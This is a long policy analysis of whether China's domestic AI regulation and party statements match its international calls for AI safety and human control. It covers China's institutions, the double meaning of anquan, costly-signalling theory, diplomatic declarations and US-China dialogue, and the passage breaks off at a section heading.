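# Does China's AI policy at home match what it says about AI safety abroad?

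## How a government's sincerity can be tested

China's leaders regularly warn other governments about artificial intelligence. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must be secure, controllable and always under human control, according to *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. He also called for laws, technological monitoring, early-warning systems and emergency-response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). On 19 November, he told President Trump at a summit in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which cites Xinhua. Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects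 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Whether China's leaders act on the warning at home depends a good deal on what counts as acting and whose actions one looks at.

### Who decides

The most useful map of the Chinese bodies is Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote for an American audience. The bodies that matter here are these:

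- The Central Committee, a few hundred senior members of the Communist Party, meets in full sessions ("plenums") and adopts the party's long-range decisions.
- The Politburo consists of China's 24 top officials. It holds study sessions on chosen subjects, which the newsletter AI Safety in China treats as important signals of the leadership's priorities.
- The State Council is the cabinet, and issues the major development plans for AI.
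- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and has led the writing and enforcement of the binding rules on AI.
- TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, turns policy into technical standards that companies can follow.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the ministries.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signs the CAC's AI rules, does much of the technical work behind them and leads on industrial uses.
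- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds large national projects and advises the leadership on where the science is going.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy, which its Department of Arms Control coordinates.

Some of these are party bodies, some are state bodies and some are both. Sheehan writes that real power lies with the party, which controls the state organisations through direct reporting lines or through party committees inside them. The CAC, for example, is also the office of a party commission whose chairman, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff. Yet almost all of China's AI regulations come from the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC. Party documents are therefore the best place to find the leadership's direction, while companies' actual obligations are set out in what the regulators issue.

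### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (the absence of accidental harm) and security (protection against threats, including political ones). A translator into English usually has to choose between these meanings, which a Chinese drafter never has to do.

In July 2024 the Central Committee promised to set up a 人工智能安全监管制度, or "AI *anquan* supervision system". *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The party's official English version of the decision, the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), describes oversight "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", but a day earlier Bloomberg (2024) had translated the same promise as an "AI security supervision system". "Safety" suggests inspectors who check whether a model might injure its users or slip out of its operators' control, while "security" suggests officers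 who guard the state against hackers, foreign saboteurs and subversive text. The context leaves both readings open, because the clause is in a chapter on national security but in a paragraph that also covers workplace accidents, food and drugs. In that same paragraph, the official translation uses both "biosafety and biosecurity" for a single Chinese term.

In older and more technical documents, too, *anquan* can mean either safety or security. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) presented a Chinese think tank's white paper under the title "AI Security", although the paper's discussion of the term starts with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the fears of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which an English reader would consider matters of safety. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a set of principles for other countries, uses *anquan* for an outlook on security between states, for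 the security of society and for a quality of the technology itself, all within a few paragraphs of the text on the CAC's social-media channel (网信中国, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023). Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, keeps both senses by writing "safety/security", which is clumsy but probably the most accurate option.

In September 2024 TC260 published the first version of an AI *anquan* governance framework, which covers the word's whole range of meanings. China Media Project (2024), a research group that follows Chinese media and party language, examined it in detail. The framework does not rule out that an AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. It also covers leaks of state secrets, foreign governments that block the AI supply chain, and threats to "ideological security". A foreign delegate who agrees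 to "safety" is therefore agreeing to part of what the framework covers.

### Three things called a gap

Critics who say China's actions don't match its words may mean any of three things, and each supports a different conclusion.

One sign of insincerity is contradiction, when a government says one thing and does the opposite. If Beijing urged the world to test dangerous models but told its own developers to skip the tests, that would count heavily against its sincerity. Weak enforcement can be a milder case. The CAC issued rules in November 2022 that required watermarks on AI-generated video, and nearly two years later China Media Project found that some large companies removed the marks for paying customers while the authorities seemed to tolerate it. Lax enforcement has many causes, though, and a rule about watermarks has little bearing on mass harm.

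An apparent gap between words and actions can also come from a difference in meaning. Chinese officials may do exactly what they announced, while outsiders understood the announcement differently. China's standard for generative AI names more than 30 "safety" risks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observed in a note on its translation that some of these, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, are widely recognized internationally, while others are specific to China's censored internet. China Media Project argued in a later article that such standards put the regime's political security first. If so, the state is keeping its word about *anquan* ("safety" or "security"), and foreigners were wrong to take the term to mean protection from catastrophe. The meaning can also change. Sheehan agrees that the CAC long concentrated on political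 content, but reports that over the past two years or so it has begun to address other risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of human control.

The last is an unfulfilled promise. The supervision system promised in July 2024 is one of some 300 reform measures that the party means to complete by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. It is therefore too early in 2026 to call the promise broken, but the case for doing so will be much stronger if there is still no system in 2030.

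### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars of international relations have studied for decades how one state can tell whether another means what it says. They start from the premise that a statement does not help distinguish a sincere government from an insincere one if both would make it. An act is more informative if an insincere government would avoid it because of what it would have to give up or risk. The literature calls such an act a costly signal.

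*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, is the standard account of how leaders can make their signals credible. It distinguishes two ways. A leader can tie his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he backs down, such as making a public commitment that voters at home will punish him for breaking. Or he can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do, and that the model doesn't explain why.

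Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more types of costly signal, based on when the sender bears the cost and whether its later actions change that cost. Installment costs come later regardless of what the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them by following through. Quek then tested how credible people found each type. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a low cost made a signal no more credible than a costless statement, while a high cost made it much more credible. Only reducible costs made a difference even when they were low. The experiments measured what observers believe, which may differ from what they ought to believe, but they suggest that token gestures persuade few people.

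CSET researchers have applied the four types to AI. They class unilateral policy statements and votes in international bodies as tied hands, and licensing rules and test facilities as sunk costs. They class lasting verification schemes and the tracking of chips in data centres as installments, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. The tied-hands type fits China badly because it works only if somebody will punish a broken promise. Chinese leaders face no electorate, so the punishment would have to come from foreign partners or from within the party.

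Fearon's examples are mostly threats, but a state that warns about AI and offers to cooperate is trying to reassure. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is harder to make credible than threats, partly because a rising state gains from looking cooperative while it is still weaker, whatever it plans to do later. Yoder illustrates this with China's conduct in the early 2000s. Convincing signals also hurt honest senders. A government that sincerely feared AI might still refuse to slow its developers if it expected a rival to race ahead. Outsiders also cannot easily tell why a government acted, because one act can serve several aims.

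Speeches can still be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a threatened state that can arm, look for allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. Words that may provoke such reactions are risky to say, so even talk alone can shift beliefs about a state's intentions.

Ordered by price, with the cheapest at the top, the evidence about China runs roughly like this:

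| Evidence | What it costs Beijing | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and statements abroad | Some embarrassment if it does nothing | A wish for standing, or for looser American chip controls |
| Party documents and Politburo study sessions | Leaders' time, and a line that officials can later invoke | Routine agenda-setting |
| Voluntary frameworks and standards | Staff time, and some burden on companies | Ambition to shape world standards |
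| Research money and test laboratories | Public funds | Safer products sell better |
| Binding rules that officials enforce | Slower releases and lost revenue, year after year | Control of political content |
| A military or commercial capability that China gives up | Power and growth | Very little |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, because even an act that requires a large sacrifice is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe if the government had another good reason to do it. Much of what China has published on frontier risks is in the middle rows. When TC260 issued its revised framework in 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC had not rushed to make new binding law since its generative AI rules and was keeping its influence through updates to the framework.

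### A worked example

One claim to test is that Beijing would make sacrifices at home to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass harm because somebody misuses it for biological, chemical or cyber attacks or because people lose control of it. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. The example starts by giving the claim a 50% probability.

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the number by which to multiply the odds that the claim is true. A speech about AI risk might be 95% likely from a government that would make sacrifices for AI safety and 85% likely from one that would not. The ratio is 95/85, or about 1.12, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.12 to 1, a probability of about 53%.

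| Observation (invented figures) | Likely if true | Likely if false | Ratio | Probability moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders give a speech on AI risk | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| A binding safety rule delays releases | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| No such rule exists | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 34% |

Adopting the rule is strong evidence of sincerity, because a government that did not care would hardly ever do it. The speech is very weak evidence. The absence of a rule tells us less than its presence would, since on these figures even a sincere government has only a 50% chance of having one. That chance should rise with time. If a sincere government would be 80% likely to have acted by some later date, finding no rule then would lower the probability that the government is sincere from 50% to about 17%.

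Two errors are easy to make in this sort of calculation. The first is counting the same evidence repeatedly. Ten speeches would raise the probability to 75% if each were independent, but a government that gives one such speech will probably give ten, whatever it believes. The second is ignoring the motive for a rule. Suppose the rule that delays releases is a censorship rule, and that a government that fears catastrophe and one that cares only about political control are each 90% likely to adopt it. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 50%, however much the rule costs the companies.

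### Limits of the test

Beijing is not a single actor with a single belief, as the arithmetic assumes. The foreign ministry speaks to other governments and the CAC writes the rules, so a mismatch between them may come from poor coordination or rivalry rather than dishonesty. Sheehan warns that outsiders find the turf wars very hard to follow, and he calls parts of his own account informed speculation. He also says that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, while those with power often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to deal with them.

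A government's aims also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership views China's technological standing and economy. Strict or permissive policy in one phase is therefore poor evidence of the government's aims in the next.

Published sources give little access to what leaders say in private, to unpublished instructions or to military programmes. A rule that nobody can find may still exist as an internal order, and that possibility should move the 34% in the example back towards 50%. Even ordinary administrative facts can stay hidden. The leadership apparently gave the NDRC its coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared without announcing it. Sheehan can point to little public evidence of the role except that, since mid-2023, the commission has been listed second among the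 signatories of key regulations.

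## What China tells other governments about AI safety

Chinese officials have promised other governments less than their warnings about human control might suggest. The foreign ministry's arms-control department lists the main documents in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. The seven entries, none of which is a treaty, run from a position paper on AI ethics in November 2022 to an initiative on international cooperation in September 2025. One concerns military uses, and another sets out how China will help developing countries build up their own AI.

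### The declarations of 2023 to 2025

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in a speech to the countries in the Belt and Road, his programme of infrastructure building abroad (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The ministry's official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security".

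A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), sorts the proposals into development, security and governance. The most concrete proposal is a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, which Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported along with calls for laws on privacy and data security. The initiative also makes developers responsible for keeping AI under human control, a phrase Xi used in Shanghai nearly three years later, in 2026. Most of the proposals are things that "we" or "all countries" should do, and China made very few commitments of its own.

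Two weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories said the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and singled out the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which includes testing them. The Chinese initiative doesn't address catastrophe as directly. But China's signature on a joint text shows only that it was willing to accept the wording, and the declaration left each signatory to decide how to act on it.

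China also accepted an American lead at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-sponsored resolution on safe, reliable and trustworthy AI. China supported it despite American export controls on its AI industry, as Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* noted. That July the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in "capacity-building", which means helping countries with little AI to acquire more.

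The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) came out of the World AI Conference two weeks before the Central Committee promised its *anquan* supervision system. It acknowledges "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics". It also stresses the need to promote the development and application of AI "while ensuring safety, reliability, controllability and fairness in the process", which makes safety a condition on the development it sets out to promote.

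Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the party's top leadership committee, gave the best-known version of this idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He compared safety measures to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence. He also warned against disorderly competition between countries. Ding's rank gives the remark some weight, since he helps set policy, but he was addressing foreign investors and officials whom China had good reason to reassure.

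China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by the World AI Conference in July 2025, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity", but one with "unprecedented risks and challenges". Two months later, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called at the United Nations for "the rights of all countries to develop AI" and for an equal share in decisions and benefits, according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). His remarks suggest that calling AI a public good implies a claim to access, and they bring to mind American limits on the sale of advanced chips.

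### Xi in Shanghai, and a new organisation

Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 is the fullest statement on AI so far by China's top leader to a foreign audience. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), makes four "observations", on innovation, risk, culture and global governance. In the first, Xi urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity". In the second, he called for human control and early-warning systems, and near the end of the speech he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

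The last phrase attracted the most attention from specialists. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She did not think it proved that China's leaders worry about alignment (whether an AI system's goals match those of its makers) the way foreign safety researchers do. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks may hint at such a worry, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the design of the model itself.

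Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, in the same forum, noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas leaders used to leave it to the end of a speech or mention it dutifully. In her view, Chinese decision-makers considered the dangers of the most capable models remote while Chinese models lagged behind, and they now need to engage with foreign concerns to be credible leaders. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. The timing of the speech does not help to settle this, because an increase in either the danger or the diplomatic reward would produce much the same speech.

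Translators again rendered the word *anquan* differently. In the official English version, Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), a bilingual version from the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety".

Xi's numerical promises were all about development. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, set up application centres with six regional groupings, and give 30 countries access to an AI-powered weather-warning system. On safety, Xi said that China was "continuously improving" its laws, policies and ethical principles, a statement with no date or threshold that outsiders could check. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China said in DigiChina's forum that she expected the speech to lead to more testing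 of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered there. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They pledged to follow a "people-centered approach" and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article's summary of the agreement does not mention inspections, a duty to report accidents or any power to restrain a developer.

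UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the conference and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Schaefer saw WAICO as an attempt to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She wanted to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that it was making progress. WAICO requires money and diplomatic effort from China, so it is more than talk. But influence over the developing world's rules and markets would justify both even if nobody in Beijing feared a catastrophe, so WAICO is weak evidence that Beijing is concerned about catastrophic risk.

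The evidence is better for China's promise to share. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026), an official report of the conference, put total downloads of China's open-source models at more than 10 billion. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, pointed to two documents that appeared around the conference. In one, the NDRC wrote of contributing "global public scientific goods" to developing countries. In the other, the CAC devoted a section of its proposals on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to respect for "diverse governance models". The two agencies that matter most for AI policy at home were therefore also addressing foreigners.

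A month later Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, took the same four points to a UN meeting in Xi'an. Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, was a little more specific about danger than Xi had been. He mentioned models that can reportedly attack critical infrastructure, and said that issues of AI safety and security had caused widespread worry during the year. He then offered China's domestic record as proof of its good faith, citing three things an outsider can check: its rules on generative AI, its safety governance framework and its faster work on AI legislation.

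### The talks with Washington

Talks with the United States test China's statements on AI safety more than a conference does, because the other side can ask for something in return. The two governments held their first formal meeting on AI on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the meeting produced no joint statement, common project or new rules, but describes the tone as fairly positive. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about export controls on chips.

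The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with support from the CAC, the NDRC and the technology ministries. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. This fits Geopolitechs' conclusion that Beijing treated the meeting largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had used talks on climate, while Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. If that is right, China's willingness to talk about AI partly reflects its wish for calmer relations.

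In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to put in place while the two countries were competing.

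At about the same time, Chinese scholars close to the policy debate set out terms for cooperation, though the newsletter AI Safety China stresses that their views are not official. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed narrow exchanges, for example on how to evaluate a model's safety or how to communicate after an accident. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured sharing incident reports and testing methods, but wrote that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Both wanted cooperation on particular risks, and the newsletter does not mention either of them proposing a limit on how capable models may become.

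The next summit, in Washington in September, produced more definite results. In a fact sheet on 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and a channel through which each government could contact the other about serious incidents. Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

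In a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of the dialogue as already established. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would be more informative than any declaration so far, because each government would have to show the other how it tests models. Bessent added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

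Six days after his speech, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi and Trump still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on the safety risks of "artificial intelligence", rather than using the new American term. Both sides pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

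On 20 November, after Trump had returned home, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump, who according to Euronews had rejected global regulation the day before, told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is also unclear whether the dialogue had held the meeting that the White House promised by November. The presidents expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

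### How far the caution goes

None of the Chinese documents and speeches described above includes a request to slow AI development. Xi wanted AI to gallop like a fine horse, "with both speed and stability". Sun compared development and security to the two wings of a bird, and said security matters because without it "there will not be any development". In Ding's metaphor, too, the purpose of the brakes is to let the driver accelerate.

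China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, came closest to asking for a delay. Before the May summit he proposed that the two countries "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety China. Taken literally, this would mean that developers must finish certain safety tests before they proceed. But Xie also spoke of a "race to the top" on safety, and one metaphor is not enough to conclude that China wants a delay.

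Beijing had an obvious opportunity to be clearer in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI developer Anthropic, published an essay in favour of a global slowdown. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, and he wrote that controlling the pace of AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. In the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and asked the United States to keep withholding advanced chips.

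Two days later, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the essay. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Global Times had already dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

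Guo was clear about containment but gave no view on the pace of AI development. He may have objected to any slowdown, or only to one that would leave China permanently behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked how cooperation on frontier safety would look to Beijing if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. A proposal for both countries to slow down on equal terms would have been a much better test of Chinese caution, but Washington was not offering one. The day before Guo spoke, Trump had said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls to slow AI.

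The caution China expresses abroad is real but limited. Its officials ask for laws, monitoring, early warning, tests, protection against misuse and contact between governments. They do not name a level of capability too dangerous to build, or a test result that should make a developer stop.

Chinese officials also use much of their language about AI safety to criticise the United States. In the paragraph on human control in his speech, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, understood as an objection to American curbs on sharing technology. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI should not "slide into competition and confrontation", according to China Daily (2026). A country subject to chip controls would want to make these criticisms whether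 or not it feared AI.

### Claims to test at home

Diplomatic texts don't show whether the people who approve them believe them, or what the agencies that regulate developers will do. A phrase such as "under human control" can mean anything from a stop button to political supervision. Officials who say nothing in public about slowing AI development may simply see no advantage in being the first to offer it.

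What the texts do provide is a set of claims that domestic evidence can support or contradict:

- **China takes AI's risks seriously.** If so, officials should raise the same dangers when no foreigners are listening, pay for research on them and impose rules that cost developers something. The Bletchley wording sets the bar at catastrophic harm, which rules about political content would not meet.
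- **AI stays under human control.** This implies that Chinese developers, and the armed forces, must be able to supervise and stop the systems they use.
- **AI is centred on people.** The phrase is in both the 2023 initiative and the WAICO agreement. How the state uses AI on its own population is the natural place to check it.
- **AI is a shared public good.** Free access to Chinese models supports this claim. New limits on foreign access, which Arcesati says media reports have suggested, would count against it unless they answered a specific danger.
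- **Competition should not be disorderly.** Ding, Mao and Guo all said something of the kind to foreigners. At home it would mean that the government is willing to restrain its own companies and local authorities when they race each other, even at some cost to growth.

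## What party leaders say about AI risk at home

Chinese officials learn what the leadership wants partly from texts their party branches assign. In May 2025 the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) gave its party branches a list of 12 compulsory readings, the third of which was the official account of a Politburo study session on AI. Eight days after the plenum ended in summer 2024, Fujian province's drug regulator reprinted the CPC Central Committee's reform decision, in which the Committee promised an AI *anquan* supervision system.

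Lower officials have to learn party leaders' domestic speeches and writings, and agencies can quote them when they want a new rule or a bigger budget. So if the leaders' warnings abroad are sincere, similar warnings should appear in these texts too.

### The study sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018 and its second on 25 April 2025. Under Xi it has held study sessions about every six weeks, according to a translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), so it must have held some 50 on other subjects in between. Usually an outside expert lectures, the members discuss the lecture, Xi gives a speech, and Xinhua publishes a summary, or readout. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted by DigiChina, says the sessions also serve to send signals to lower officials, build consensus among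 the leaders, help carry out policy and improve the leaders' image.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Keep core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | Master high-end chips and basic software |
| Uses | Industry, health care, smart cities, government decisions, public security | Old and new industries, scientific research |
| Other countries | Gain the initiative in global competition | Win superiority, help poorer countries, agree on global rules |
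| Description of risk | "Potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Specific dangers named | None | None |
| Remedies | Research on legal, ethical and social issues; laws, institutions and ethical principles | Faster work on laws, policies, norms and ethics; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Share of text on technology, its uses and support for it | About 60% | About 40% |
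| Share of text on risk | About 6% | About 10% |

The shares are based on rough word counts of the English translations by DigiChina and CSET. The passage on risk is about 75 words long in both years. Its share grew because the whole readout shrank from about 1,200 words to about 700.

In 2018 Xi's remedies for AI risk were research and better laws. In 2025 he also wanted systems that would detect trouble and respond to it. The newsletter AI Safety in China considered this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. Xi also used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI in 2025, and the newsletter found no earlier case of the Chinese government doing so. The Shanghai Declaration had used a similar phrase, "unprecedented challenges", nine months before.

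Specialists disagreed about how much this meant. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. Xi didn't mention generative AI, large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most intellectual work), and the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialised in computer vision. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter, thought it was unusual for a document of this rank to include a whole paragraph on safety, but concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, hardly discussed risk and read the session as bad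 news for the American chipmaker Nvidia, good news for its Chinese rival Huawei, and a sign that Xi wanted AI to spread through the economy much faster.

Singer also saw the speech as a sign that the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new body that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, was gaining influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made the same suggestion in June. But Xi's wording may have come from elsewhere. The 2024 plenum had already called for "monitoring, early warning, and responding to scientific and technological security risks", alongside self-sufficiency in the basic conditions for research (quoted in Geopolitechs, *Tech Policy in the Decision of China's 3rd Plenary*). Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in ethical guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan of February 2025. Xi was applying to AI a formula that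 Chinese officials already used for other hazards, so the speech was less of a breakthrough than Singer suggested, though agencies may find a familiar formula easier to act on.

The slogan that ends the risk passage is even less informative. In 2018 and again in 2025, Xi wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The 2025 readout's passage on chips uses the same word for "controllable" to describe the hardware and software that China should build for itself (Chinese and English text in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*). There it means free from foreign dependence, according to a note in DigiChina's forum. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) judged that senior leaders had used the slogan for years with national security and sovereign control in mind, rather than the technical safety of the systems.

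Ten days before the 2025 session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the slogan in an essay for *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal. He wrote that AI could reshape civilisation and the balance of global power, and that China needed better risk assessment and prevention. AI Safety in China took the slogan as a hint that he was worried about losing control of AI. But Chen also complained that advanced nations were maliciously blocking latecomers, so he could just as well have meant control over the supply of technology.

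### The promise of July 2024

The Third Plenum's 12-character clause on AI, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally means "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", according to Sheehan. The official English version, "oversight systems", is a little softer because "oversight" suggests mainly watching over something, while 监管 (*jianguan*) also covers regulating it. The last word, 制度 (*zhidu*), means a standing set of rules or institutions, so the party promised something more lasting than an inspection campaign.

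Sheehan inferred from the items around the clause, which range from disaster relief to food safety and biological hazards, that the party had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. But the item immediately before the clause is a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system, which would fit a narrower concern with hackers and leaks.

Xi chaired the group that drafted the decision. According to Hutong Research's *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* and Sheehan's map of the Chinese bodies, his deputies included Ding Xuexiang and Cai Qi, whose party commission supervises the CAC, the regulator of what Chinese people may read online. Six months later, Ding presented China's approach to AI safety to foreigners at Davos, where he compared safety to a car's brakes.

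The party also published books and articles to explain the decision to officials. *AI Policy in China* (2024), by Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, describes the most authoritative of them, a volume of study materials that Xi edited with other top leaders. According to Ng, the volume advises officials to look ahead and to keep the risks of AI as low as possible. It groups AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, and refers favourably to the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. These references suggest that the purpose is not only to censor chatbots, since none of those models is about protecting a ruling party from criticism.

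Sheehan found the follow-up texts more mixed. An official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. An opinion article in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to addressing them. Its author wanted research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

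CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* contains another official guide, compiled by two party publishing houses, one under the propaganda department and the other under the department that manages officials' careers. The answer on productivity lists AI, quantum technology and biotechnology among the technologies behind a new industrial revolution. Overall, this study material for officials describes AI as both a public hazard and a source of growth, but it covers growth in much more detail.

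### Catastrophe or content control

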